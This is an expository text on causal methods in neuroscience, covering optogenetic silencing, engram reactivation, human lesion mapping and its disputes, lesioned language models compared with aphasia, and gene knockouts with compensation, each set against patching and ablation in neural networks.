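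In the first stage, silencing severely worsened detection (p < 0.001). Detection was still worse when persistent silencing began on the transition day, but it improved over the following sessions. On the sixth full day of persistent silencing, thresholds did not differ significantly from those on trials without light on the first full day of the third stage (p = 0.15).

The impairment returned as soon as silencing became intermittent again. On the first full day after the switch, 11 mice did worse on silenced trials than on normal ones, and worse than on the last full day of persistent silencing (p < 0.05 for both). By the fourth day, silencing impaired them about as much as it had at the end of the first stage. Quintana and colleagues infer that V1 is instructive in this task, and that mice use it by default even after learning to perform the task without it.

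The mice's success rate in the first fifth of a persistent session was about the same as at the end of the previous one (p = 0.82). This is evidence against the possibility that V1 is permissive and the other area adjusts during each session, then loses its adjustment overnight, when V1 is active again. In that case, the mice should have done badly at the start of every persistent session and improved by its end. The first fifth lasted about 11 minutes, so this comparison could miss an adjustment that took only a few minutes. Such a rapid adjustment is less likely, though, because the mice showed no clear recovery during the half-session of persistent silencing on the transition day.

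The evidence on how quickly the mice recovered is weaker. For the first full day of persistent silencing, the main text gives p < 0.05 for the difference from earlier silenced trials and p = 0.12 for the difference from normal trials, which indicates recovery. A figure legend gives p = 0.12 and p < 0.01 for the same comparisons, respectively, which would mean the mice had not yet recovered. The inference about V1's role depends more on the later return of the impairment than on this day.

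The light also did not silence V1 completely. In recordings from three mice, brief light reduced V1's response to a full-contrast pattern by 83%, and continuous light reduced it by 76%. Some mice may have learned to use the remaining activity instead of switching to other circuits. V1 would then still be a source of the information, which would weaken the claim that other areas had replaced it. The substantial recovery after lesions, however, is evidence that other areas can replace V1.

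### Putting activity back

Optogenetic silencing resembles ablation more than activation patching, because it removes activity without replacing it with activity from another occasion. The closest biological equivalent to restoring a stored activation is reactivating neurons that were active during an earlier experience.

Sakaguchi and Hayashi describe how Liu and colleagues did this in mice. Active neurons switch on a gene called *c-fos*. The researchers had linked this gene's control region to a system that makes channelrhodopsin. The drug doxycycline blocks the system.

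1. With doxycycline present, the researchers put mice in cage A and shone light into the dentate gyrus of the hippocampus. The mice did not freeze.
2. They withdrew the drug and gave the mice shocks in cage B. Neurons active during this experience began to make channelrhodopsin.
3. They restored the drug, returned the mice to cage A, and turned the light on and off. The mice froze only when the light was on.

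Mice that had not received shocks did not freeze in response to the light, so stimulating the dentate gyrus was not enough by itself to cause freezing. The effect depended on what the tagged neurons had been active for. In patching terms, activity from the cage B experience was sufficient to produce the cage B response in cage A.

The stimulation matches the original activity only loosely, though. Flashes of light make the tagged neurons fire together in a rhythm the experimenter chooses, rather than in the order and at the rates they fired during the shocks. The system also tags neurons that were active for other reasons while the drug was absent. The rest of the brain still responds to cage A.

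This mixture can become part of a memory. Sakaguchi and Hayashi describe a related experiment by Garner and colleagues, who tagged neurons active in one cage and later used a drug to activate them while giving mice shocks in another. Afterwards, the mice froze only when they were in the second cage and the drug was activating the tagged neurons. They had apparently learned to fear the combination, a state that no cage would have produced naturally.

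Patterned stimulation gives finer control. Papaioannou and Medini explain how researchers first watch neurons through a microscope, using a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and then choose which ones to stimulate. The stimulating laser activates an opsin only where a cell absorbs two photons at almost the same moment, which happens only near the focus of the beam. A spatial light modulator splits the laser into many small beams, each aimed at a different neuron. Recent systems can control several hundred neurons this way. In some experiments, animals could detect the stimulation when only a few neurons were activated.

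An experimenter could thus record which neurons respond to one picture and activate those same neurons while the animal looks at another. This design is close to a patching experiment, but the recording would be much less complete than a network's stored activations. Common microscopes take from less than one to 60 images per second. At 30 images per second, each image covers 33 milliseconds, while a spike lasts about one millisecond. The calcium signal also mainly reflects spikes and misses much of the weaker input that determines whether a neuron is about to fire.

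Replacing activity is even harder than adding it. A stimulated neuron still receives its usual input and may fire extra spikes, and neurons that were silent in the earlier recording may now be active. Papaioannou and Medini note that researchers can combine stimulation with optical inhibition, which could remove some of the unwanted spikes, but only in neurons the researchers can see and control. The rest of the brain is in a new state on every trial, so researchers still have to average over many trials to estimate the effect of the inserted pattern.

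## Patients with brain lesions, and language models lesioned to resemble them

An experimenter who uses light to silence part of a mouse's brain chooses the place and the moment, and can test the same animal a minute later with the light off. Researchers who study people with brain damage don't choose where or when it occurs. They usually meet the patient after the injury, so they have to estimate how the patient would have scored before it, for example from schooling or from vocabulary, which often survives. In most strokes, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain, so the damage follows the branches of the blood vessels and often crosses several areas with different functions. Patients may also have had months or years to recover, in which case a test measures the combined effect of the damage and the recovery.

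### H.M. and a pair of twins

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. Afterwards H.M. formed almost no lasting memories of facts or events. He is one of the few patients who took a useful test before the damage. His IQ was 104 just before the operation and 112 less than two years later, so he had not lost his general intelligence. The psychologist Brenda Milner also found that he got better over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although each day he did not remember having tried it before.

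When Scoville and Milner described H.M. in 1957, they compared him with other patients who had undergone similar operations. One had lost the amygdala and nearby cortex on both sides but kept the hippocampus, and had no lasting memory problem. Scoville and Milner concluded that new memories depend on the hippocampus and the cortex next to it.

Scoville believed he had removed tissue from H.M.'s brain to a depth of 8 centimetres, but brain scans in the 1990s showed that the depth was nearer 5 and that part of the hippocampus remained. After H.M.'s death in 2008, Annese and colleagues cut his brain into 2,401 slices, which confirmed this and revealed a small area of damage in the left frontal lobe. H.M. had also lost most of his amygdala and had lived through years of seizures and medication, and one patient can't show which part of such a lesion caused which symptom.

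Similar brain lesions can have different effects even in identical twins. In 2012 Becker and colleagues described twin sisters with Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that can destroy the amygdala. Both sisters had similarly extensive damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. One sister, but not the other, recognised fearful faces, startled more strongly while looking at frightening pictures, as most people do, and had a social circle of normal size. In the less impaired sister, fearful faces produced unusually strong activity in parts of the premotor and parietal cortex, and the researchers suggest that these areas had compensated for the amygdala. In a later experiment, however, both sisters had panic attacks after breathing air with 35% carbon dioxide.

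The sisters show how much two people with the same genes and nearly the same damage can still differ, but comparing them can't show the effect of losing the amygdala, since neither had an intact one. Unrelated patients vary too. In one sample, only four of nine patients with damage to MT, an area that responds to visual motion, had trouble perceiving motion. Another 21 patients had trouble perceiving motion without damage to MT.

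### Single and double dissociations

H.M.'s memory loss with normal intelligence is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. This pattern may occur only because the impaired task is harder. Suppose two tasks draw on the same mental resource, and the first needs 80 units while the second needs 50. A patient with 65 units left will fail the first and pass the second, even though both tasks use the same mechanisms.

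A double dissociation rules out the loss of a single resource as the explanation for both patients' deficits. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described K.F., who after a head injury could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits but learned lists of words normally. H.M. could repeat a normal string of digits but could not learn the lists. If both abilities depended on one resource, and more of it never lowered either score, H.M.'s worse learning would mean that he had less of it than K.F. He should then have repeated no more digits than K.F., but he repeated several more.

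The argument holds only if the two men's minds were organised alike before their injuries, so that a given amount of r would produce the same scores in both. It also requires that the damage only took something away, and that neither man had found a new way to do the task. The scores must be reliable, and the researchers must not have picked two odd cases from hundreds of patients, some of whom will show opposite patterns by chance. Even then, the argument shows only that the tasks don't depend on a single shared quantity. The brain need not have a separate module for each task, since networks without separate modules can also show double dissociations.

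### Mapping symptoms voxel by voxel

Group studies combine many patients with different lesions. The usual method is voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, which divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each one.

1. Scan each patient and align the scan with a standard brain, so that each voxel covers the same anatomical place in everyone.
2. Trace the lesion, and give every voxel inside it a 1 and every other voxel a 0. In *Declined connectivity of thalamus and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in post-stroke cognitive impairment*, a neurologist did the tracing without knowing the patients' cognitive scores.
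3. Discard voxels that are damaged in very few patients. *Network‐level disconnectivity tracks poststroke depressive symptom improvement* kept only those with damage in at least 10% of participants.
4. At each remaining voxel, compare the scores of patients with and without damage there.
5. Correct for the number of tests.

A common choice for step 4 is the t statistic,

t = (m₁ − m₀) / ( s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ),

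where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the n₁ patients with damage at that voxel and the n₀ without, and s is the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose that 20 patients with damage name 40 pictures on average, 80 patients without it name 50, and s is 12. The denominator is 12 × 0.25 = 3, so t is −3.33, which would be strong evidence if this were the only test. But with 100,000 voxels and no real effects, about 5,000 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Many studies therefore control the false discovery rate, which keeps the expected share of false results among the reported voxels below 5%.

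Step 4 treats each voxel separately, although a stroke rarely damages only one. Suppose that losing either of two small areas, A₁ or A₂, causes a deficit, and that a third area, B, lies between them and plays no part in the task. Of 100 patients, 20 have lost A₁ and B, another 20 have lost A₂ and B, and 5 have lost only B. The other 55 have no damage to any of these areas.

| Area | Deficit among patients with damage there | Deficit among patients without damage there | Difference |
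|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 75 points |
| A₂ | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 75 points |
| B | 40 of 45 (89%) | 0 of 55 (0%) | 89 points |

The map would therefore peak at B, the one area that has nothing to do with the deficit.

Mah and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured this error with scans of 581 stroke patients. They kept the real lesions but simulated the deficits, so they knew which site was responsible for each one. The standard method misplaced the site by about 16 millimetres on average, far enough to reach a neighbouring fold of the cortex. The error comes from the pattern of the lesions, so a new study of stroke patients is likely to repeat it, and a larger sample will make the wrong location look more certain. Researchers avoid this problem in a network by patching each component separately on the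 same prompts.

Mah and colleagues proposed machine-learning methods that consider all voxels together. Sperber and Karnath (2017) replied that the simulations had left out two standard precautions, adjusting for lesion size and excluding rarely damaged voxels. In their own simulations with 274 patients, these precautions greatly reduced the error. Two years later, Karnath's group found that one popular multivariate method displaced its maps about as much as the voxel-by-voxel method did.

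A recent simulation, *Methodological choices strongly modulate the sensitivity and specificity of lesion-symptom mapping analyses*, used the scans of 959 stroke survivors. In this simulation, multivariate methods matched the shape of the true region better, but voxel-by-voxel tests covered more of it and more often found at least part of it. *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* looks for the set of regions in a brain atlas whose total damage best predicts the patients' scores. None of these methods can separate two areas that strokes always damage together, because no patient in the data has lost only one of them.

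### Diaschisis and lesion network mapping

Even a perfect map of the dead tissue would not show everything the injury changed. In 1914 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow called the loss of function in intact regions connected to the damage diaschisis. For example, after a stroke in one cerebral hemisphere, blood flow often falls in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which the stroke has not touched but which receives much of its input from the damaged side. In the songbird experiments described earlier, HVC likewise worked badly for a day or more after the loss of Nif.

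The timing of a test can affect what researchers conclude from a lesion. In the first week, a region that the dead tissue used to excite may be underactive (diaschisis), so researchers may attribute that region's function to the dead tissue. A year later, they may miss a function the dead tissue used to perform because other regions have taken it over.

Lesions in quite different places can cause the same symptom. Aaron Boes and colleagues developed lesion network mapping in 2015 on the idea that such lesions might all interrupt one network. Researchers take scans of healthy people at rest and calculate how strongly activity at the site of each lesion correlates with activity in every other voxel. They then overlay the resulting maps for all patients with the symptom and look for voxels connected to nearly all the lesions. *Declined connectivity of thalamus and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex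 in post-stroke cognitive impairment* used scans of 91 healthy older people and required an overlap of more than 95%. Finally, researchers compare the combined map with maps for other symptoms, or for patients without the symptom.

The evidence from this method is only partly causal. Because the lesion came before the symptom, it is reasonable to infer that damage at that site contributed to the symptom. The connections, however, are correlations measured in other people's brains. If every lesion connects to one hub, the network as a whole may be involved, but no one has yet tested what happens when the hub itself is damaged or stimulated.

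In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a more basic criticism. They had noticed that maps for addiction, psychosis, migraine and many other conditions looked almost the same, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. More than 200 published studies and at least seven clinical trials had relied on the method.

A simplified calculation that leaves out the thresholds shows how this can happen. Let C be the table of correlations between all pairs of voxels in healthy people, and let ℓₖ be the list of 0s and 1s that marks lesion k. The map for that lesion is Cℓₖ, and the average over n lesions is

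(1/n) Σ Cℓₖ = C ℓ̄,

where ℓ̄ records how often each voxel was damaged. If the lesions are spread fairly evenly over the brain, the entries of ℓ̄ are nearly equal, and each voxel's value is roughly proportional to the sum of its correlations with all the others. Well-connected regions then stand out whatever the patients' symptom. Van den Heuvel's team placed imaginary lesions at random and got essentially the same map.

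Boes told The Transmitter that users of the method already knew about this convergence and handled it with well-matched comparison groups. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who have built much of their work on the method. They concluded that the maps do differ between conditions. They say that van den Heuvel's team did not test for specificity, while van den Heuvel thinks such tests can't fix a method that draws every map from a single table of connections.

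In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested lesion network mapping against random lesions. They moved each patient's lesion to random places in the brain 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and the overlap between lesions, and kept only voxels whose overlap was higher than random placement would produce. The remaining voxels were mainly in the visual system for 40 patients with visual deficits, included the hippocampus for 43 patients with amnesia, and were mainly in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, for 20 patients with stuttering. No voxels remained for migraine, although the ordinary map had shown high overlap.

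This preprint partly supports both sides. As the critics said, an overlap map can look convincing when it contains nothing specific, but at least some symptoms do have their own pattern. The migraine group had only 11 patients, so the test may have missed a weak effect.

A good map should also help predict which patients will have which problems. *Reply* (Salvalaggio, De Filippo De Grazia and colleagues, 2021) defends an earlier comparison of several ways to predict deficits in language, vision, movement, attention and memory after a stroke. In that comparison, connections estimated from healthy people's brain activity predicted most deficits poorly. Cohen and colleagues had objected that the comparison's procedure differed from standard lesion network mapping, which predicted deficits better when Cohen's team tried it.

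### Damaging language models on purpose

Several groups have recently damaged language models to test whether the models' mistakes resemble those of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. In a model, they can control what researchers studying patients can't. In Broca's aphasia, speech is slow and effortful and sentences are short, but patients understand language fairly well. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense.

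Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, found more differences than similarities between lesioned models and people with aphasia. They tested five models with about 1 billion weights each. They damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time, setting 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its weights to zero. Each layer had seven such matrices, four in the attention heads and three in the feed-forward block. The damaged models answered prompts that tested connected writing, comprehension and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 of these answers for symptoms such as invented words or missing grammatical words. It also checked 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech, with 1,000 texts for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

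| Symptom | Human texts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Stuck in repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Some of the models' low rates are low because the averages include mild lesions, and lesions in roughly the last 30% of layers, which had almost no effect. The averaging can't explain why the models repeated themselves so much more often than people did. The models always chose the most probable next token, which probably contributed to the repetition. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that this setting can make loops worse.

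Symptoms also clustered more in the human texts than in the models'. Speech-language experts labelled 306 human texts and 255 model texts. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with 3 pairs in the model texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted the description of a classical type of aphasia, and none of the model texts did. These differences can't be due to how Gemini labels symptoms, because people labelled these texts.

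Comparisons within the models are more reliable, because Roll and colleagues could hold the model, layer and severity constant. Damage to feed-forward blocks more often caused vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, while damage to attention more often disrupted fluency. The two profiles differed by only 3.7 percentage points on a measure that combines all symptoms, or 8.1 when the whole matrix was set to zero. Lesions in early layers caused more problems with grammar and meaning, while fluency problems peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through the layers.

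### Two reports of clinical resemblance

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, used patients' speech to help choose which components to lesion in two models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to 8 of them. The researchers trained one copy of each model on speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on speech from people with Wernicke's aphasia. They then ranked the components by how strongly they were involved in this training. To score a component, they multiplied each of its weights by the gradient of the training error with respect to that weight, then added up the absolute values of the products.

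They then went back to the original models and replaced the weights of the top-ranked components with random numbers, damaging up to 2% of all components, or about 20 experts in OLMoE. They tested the damaged models on text versions of items from the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored from 0 to 100. A person who scores below 93.8 is classed as having aphasia, and the undamaged models scored slightly above that, between 93.97 and 94.82. Scores fell as the damage grew, and they fell further than when the same number of components were chosen at random.

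This is good evidence that the chosen components matter more than average. It is weaker evidence that the damage produced two recognisable kinds of aphasia, because the total score mainly measures severity. A person who says little but understands well can have the same total as one who talks fluently but understands badly. In OLMo, both kinds of targeted damage led to similarly low scores.

Wang and colleagues also used a program that distinguishes Broca-like from Wernicke-like sentences, but they checked the copies trained on patients' speech with it, not the damaged models. For the damaged models, they give sample answers to one question, "How are you today?" OLMoE's answer with Broca damage was just yes, and OLMo's answer with Wernicke damage was "You are not an AI model." A stronger control would be to train a third copy on healthy people's speech and damage the components that copy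 used most. If this did as much harm, the targets would be components that matter for language in general.

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to match individual patients. They used LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images as well as text, and asked it to name pictures from a clinical test in a single word. In one of its 40 language layers, they chose between 10% and 100% of the units at random and multiplied each of their weights w by a noisy factor,

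w → w(1 + ε),

where ε is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. With 40 layers, 10 proportions and 10 noise levels there were 4,000 settings. Yang and colleagues ran each one with 50 different random choices, which made 200,000 damaged models.

They sorted the answers into seven categories, including correct, related in meaning, invented word and no response, and compared the counts with those of 278 people with aphasia. They counted a category as a match if the difference was no larger than the typical variation in a person's scores between two sessions. For 97.8% of the patients, at least one damaged model matched in at least six of the seven categories.

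That figure depends heavily on the size of the search. If a patient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching any one damaged model, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one match among N models would be

1 − 0.999ᴺ,

which is 0.5% for 5 models and over 99.9% for 10,000. Yang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They drew only five settings at a time, and compared them with five artificial profiles in which each category had realistic counts but the links between categories were gone. The real settings matched 34.9% of patients in at least six categories and the artificial ones matched 25.8%. When five matching categories were enough, the real settings had no advantage (62.7% against 63.4%).

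In another check, Yang and colleagues kept each patient's best layer, proportion and noise level but took the median result over the 50 random choices. The share of patients with a good match fell to 55.8%. The model also rarely made one kind of error, saying a real word that sounds like the right one. Patients who mainly made this error did so on about 38% of the pictures, compared with 8.4% for the model in its most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that the model does not look up words by their sound.

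### Why the three studies disagree

| | Roll and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Five text models, about 1 billion weights each | OLMo and OLMoE | LLaVA 1.6, with a 13-billion-weight language model |
| Damage | Weights set to zero in one matrix | Components given random weights or silenced | Noise in the weights of one layer |
| Choice of damage | All layers and matrices in turn | Components most active in learning patients' speech | The best match for each patient among 200,000 |
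| Scoring | Symptoms in written answers | Total score on a clinical test | Seven kinds of answer to pictures |
| Main control | Undamaged models; lesions matched for model, layer and severity | Random damage to as many components | Artificial profiles without links between categories |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies chose the damage. Roll and colleagues asked what errors damage to a language model usually produces, while Yang and colleagues asked whether some form of damage can reproduce a given patient's errors, so both answers can be right. Roll and colleagues also found some resemblance when they looked for the lesions most like a particular type of aphasia.

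Differences in scoring account for more of the disagreement. The loops and digressions that most distinguished the models in the first study can hardly appear in a one-word answer, and a single clinical total doesn't separate them from other kinds of error. If all three groups had scored the same answers, they might have disagreed much less.

The type of damage may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. In an early test with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues found good matches for 80.7% when they damaged the model with noise, but only 54.2% when they set weights to zero. Roll and colleagues, however, got similar results whether they replaced weights with zero or with their average. Model size may matter too, since Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after damaging a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights.

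None of the three studies gave its models time to recover, whereas the patients in the picture-naming study were on average 3.9 years past their strokes. Exact control over the model doesn't solve this problem, because the models and the patients still differ in many ways. Yang and colleagues say that similar errors do not imply similar mechanisms. A harder test, which they have not yet tried, would be to choose each patient's damaged model from picture naming alone, then see whether it also predicts how well that patient repeats sentences and understands speech.

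## Gene knockouts, and networks altered during training

A stroke damages a brain that has already developed normally, but a standard knockout mouse develops without the working gene. The difference between the mouse and its control therefore includes both the loss of the gene's product and every adjustment the mouse made to that loss as it grew. Neural networks develop through training, so a researcher can remove a component either before or after training.

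### How researchers make a knockout

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA (mRNA) and building a protein from the copy. *Gene Targeting Using Homologous Recombination in Embryonic Stem Cells* (Gerlai, 2016) describes the classical way to break a gene in mice.

1. Researchers build a piece of DNA that matches the target gene but has a foreign stretch in the middle. This stretch disables the gene and also makes cells resistant to a drug.
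2. They put the DNA into stem cells from a mouse embryo. In a few cells, it replaces the original gene.
3. They add the drug, which kills cells that did not take up the DNA. A second marker helps them discard cells in which it landed elsewhere in the genome.
4. They place the remaining cells in an early embryo, which grows into a mouse made partly of altered cells. Some of these mice produce sperm with the broken gene.
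5. They mate such a male with a normal female, then mate two offspring that each carry one broken copy. On average, a quarter of the next generation has two broken copies, half has one and a quarter has none.

The usual controls are littermates with two working copies of the gene. They share the knockout mice's parents, age and usually cage. Mice that grow up in separate litters can differ in their mothers and companions as well as in the gene. In *Cage effects on synaptic plasticity and its modulation in a mouse model*, researchers measured this influence by breeding mice without the gene *Fmr1* either alongside normal littermates or in litters where every pup lacked the gene.

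### Neighbouring genes carried along

Even littermates differ in more than the target gene. Most stem cells for this work came from 129 mice, a strain that is unusually passive, does badly at some learning tasks, and often has little or none of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Researchers therefore usually crossed these mice with another strain, C57BL/6.

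Chromosomes exchange segments when an animal makes sperm or eggs, but genes that lie close together usually stay together. The broken gene therefore tends to keep its neighbouring genes from the 129 mouse strain, while the working gene in a control littermate has neighbours from the C57BL/6 strain. Robert Gerlai warned in *Gene-targeting studies of mammalian behavior* (1996) that researchers could mistake the effect of these neighbouring genes for the effect of the mutation.

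Let r be the chance that a neighbouring gene separates from the target in one generation. A knockout from the breeding scheme above has the 129 version of that neighbour on both chromosomes with probability

(1 − r)².

This probability is 98% for a close neighbour with r = 0.01. For a gene on another chromosome, r is 0.5 and the probability is 25%, the same as in the control littermates. A larger sample averages out differences in distant genes but not in the close neighbour.

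*Defining Behavioral Phenotypes in Transgenic and Knockout Mice* recommends breeding the mutation into one chosen strain for seven generations. After seven further crosses to C57BL/6, a carrier has a 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, chance of still having the 129 version of an unlinked gene. For the close neighbour, the chance is 0.99⁷, or 93%. Gerlai cites experiments in which the flanking region still had effects after several such generations. He also points out that the mixed background can hide a real effect by making the animals within each group more variable.

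### CaMKII and spatial learning

One of the first two knockout studies of the brain concerned long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons after intense stimulation. Many researchers believed that the hippocampus uses LTP to store memories. In *Impaired spatial learning in alpha-calcium-calmodulin kinase II mutant mice*, Silva, Paylor and colleagues (1992) studied mice without αCaMKII, an enzyme that is plentiful at these connections in the hippocampus.

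The mice behaved mostly normally and had no obvious defects in brain anatomy. The receptors that start LTP also worked, but LTP itself was deficient. As the theory predicted, these mice had specific impairments in learning, including spatial learning.

The result connected a molecule, a change in neurons and a behaviour in the same animals. However, the mice had lacked the enzyme since conception and in every part of the brain, so the experiment could not show where or when learning requires it. The LTP deficit also varied with genetic background. In *CA1 Long-Term Potentiation Is Diminished but Present in Hippocampal Slices*, Hinds, Tonegawa and Malinow (1998) examined later generations of the mutants on a new inbred background. LTP was still weaker than normal, but the deficit differed in size and kind from the one first described.

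### Removing a gene from chosen cells or at a chosen time

A conditional knockout removes a gene only from certain cells. Researchers place a short DNA marker on each side of the gene without disrupting it. An enzyme called Cre cuts out whatever lies between the markers, so the mouse loses the gene only in cells that make Cre. If Cre works only in the presence of the drug tamoxifen, the researchers can also choose when to remove the gene.

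Tsien, Huerta and Tonegawa, in *The essential role of hippocampal CA1 NMDA receptor-dependent synaptic plasticity*, used a regional knockout to remove part of a receptor from the main excitatory cells of hippocampal CA1. The mice grew up without obvious abnormalities. They lacked LTP at the CA1 connections and had poor spatial memory, but learned nonspatial tasks normally. Later work found that removing αCaMKII from the forebrain caused severe learning deficits, but removing it from the cerebellum caused none.

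This method can also provide a better control, because both groups can carry the same marked gene with the same neighbouring genes and differ only in Cre. But Cre and the drug that activates it then need their own controls. One such drug, tamoxifen, partly blocks a family of enzymes that includes the molecule in the memory dispute below.

### Zebrafish that look normal without *egfl7*

Removing a gene can cause other genes to become more active. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues studied this in zebrafish in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015), using *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels. Earlier researchers had suppressed *egfl7* temporarily with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that sticks to a gene's mRNA and stops the cell from making the protein. The fish they treated had severe vessel defects.

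Rossi and colleagues deleted four letters of the gene, so it coded for a short, faulty protein. Surprisingly, the mutants looked normal and grew into fertile adults, apart from bleeding in the brain in fewer than 5% of larvae. Either the morpholino had harmed the embryos through an off-target effect, or the mutants still made some working protein, or they had compensated for its loss.

The researchers tested the first two explanations by injecting the morpholino into the offspring of parents that each had one broken copy of *egfl7*. They picked 32 embryos with vessel defects and then checked their genes. If the defects were unrelated to *egfl7*, the genotypes should have appeared in the usual proportions.

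| Working copies of *egfl7* | Expected among 32 embryos | Observed among 32 embryos with defects |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 8 | 17 |
| One | 16 | 12 |
| None | 8 | 3 |

The mutants were much less likely than expected to be affected (p = 0.0008). At half the dose, only one of 42 affected embryos was a mutant. An off-target effect should have harmed mutants as often as their siblings. Residual protein is also an unlikely explanation, because the morpholino should have suppressed it. A second method, which blocked the copying of the gene into mRNA, also caused vessel defects in normal embryos.

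Rossi and colleagues looked for compensation by measuring more than 6,000 proteins, and found only one that differed significantly between mutants and normal fish. This protein, Emilin3a, shares an important segment with Egfl7 and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. It did not increase significantly after the morpholino. Injecting mRNA for related Emilin proteins together with the morpholino prevented the circulatory defects in a significant proportion of embryos. Emilins can therefore at least partly substitute for Egfl7, although Rossi and colleagues expected other genes to contribute.

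The trigger appears to be the damaged gene or its mRNA rather than the missing protein. Fish with a harmless three-letter deletion in *egfl7* did not make more Emilin. Mutating a second gene, *vegfaa*, increased the activity of a related gene, but blocking the Vegfaa protein did not. PhDnet's *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019) describes a follow-up with *egfl7* mutants that make no defective mRNA. These fish did not compensate and had strong vessel defects. So two mutations that both eliminate a protein can have opposite visible effects.

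*Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a review of zebrafish work, attributes many mismatches between mutants and morpholino-treated fish to off-target or toxic effects of morpholinos rather than to compensation. It also reports that compensation can appear in older fish but not in younger ones with the same mutation. Testing the morpholino in mutants, as Rossi and colleagues did, shows which explanation is more likely for a particular gene.

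### The PKMζ dispute

A similar problem arose with PKMζ, an enzyme that some researchers believed maintains memories. Neurons make more of it during LTP, and it stays active without further signals. ZIP, a drug that blocks it, reversed established LTP and disrupted stored memories. But in 2013 two groups reported that mice without PKMζ had apparently normal LTP and memory, and that ZIP disrupted both in these mice too. ZIP clearly acted on something else, and PKMζ seemed unnecessary.

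Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2016), in *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory*, proposed instead that a closely related enzyme, PKCι/λ, had taken over PKMζ's role in the knockout mice. They tested this with antisense DNA, which stops neurons from making new PKMζ. In knockout mice the antisense has no target, so any effect there would be off-target.

In slices of hippocampus, the antisense prevented lasting LTP in normal mice but not in knockouts. For the memory test, mice learned to avoid a zone of a rotating platform where they received shocks. Antisense given during training impaired their memory a day later, again only in normal mice. By contrast, a drug that blocks PKCι/λ, given after LTP or memory was established, disrupted them in knockouts but not in normal mice.

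| | Normal mice | Mice without PKMζ |
|---|---|---|
| Antisense against PKMζ | Lasting LTP and memory impaired | No effect |
| Inhibitor of PKCι/λ, given later | No effect on established LTP or memory | Both disrupted |

If PKMζ were unnecessary, the antisense should have done nothing in normal mice. The statistical evidence that it affected normal and knockout mice differently is modest, however, with p = 0.041 for LTP and p = 0.049 for memory, both just under the usual threshold. In the memory test of the inhibitor, every mouse received the drug, so the test relies on other experiments to show that knockout mice remember without it. Tsokas and colleagues also acknowledge that the inhibitor may block other enzymes.

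The replacement may be imperfect. With shorter training sessions, knockout mice eventually avoided the shock zone for only about half as long as normal mice. They also failed to notice a day later that two familiar objects had swapped places, although they noticed when a single object had moved.

In July 2026, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues added a double knockout to the dispute in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial for the persistence*. They used mice that lacked PKMζ from conception and carried markers around the gene for PKCι/λ. They injected a virus carrying Cre into the hippocampus on one side and a harmless virus on the other, so each animal served as its own control. LTP lasted at least three hours on the control side, but only one to two hours where both enzymes were missing. Removing PKCι/λ from mice that still had PKMζ left LTP intact.

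For the memory test, eight mice received Cre on both sides and eight received the harmless virus. Both groups learned to avoid the shock zone within the first session. In a test a day after the last training session, the mice without either enzyme entered the shock zone about as soon as they had before training, while the others still avoided it.

The two enzymes thus behave like the inputs to the OR gate described earlier. The result is strong evidence that one of them must be present for lasting spatial memory, but it doesn't show whether normal mice use both at once or PKCι/λ takes over only after PKMζ is lost. The antisense result favours the second possibility, since suppressing PKMζ in normal mice impaired memory even though they could still make PKCι/λ. In addition, PKCι/λ rises only briefly after stimulation in normal mice but stays high for at least three hours in knockouts.

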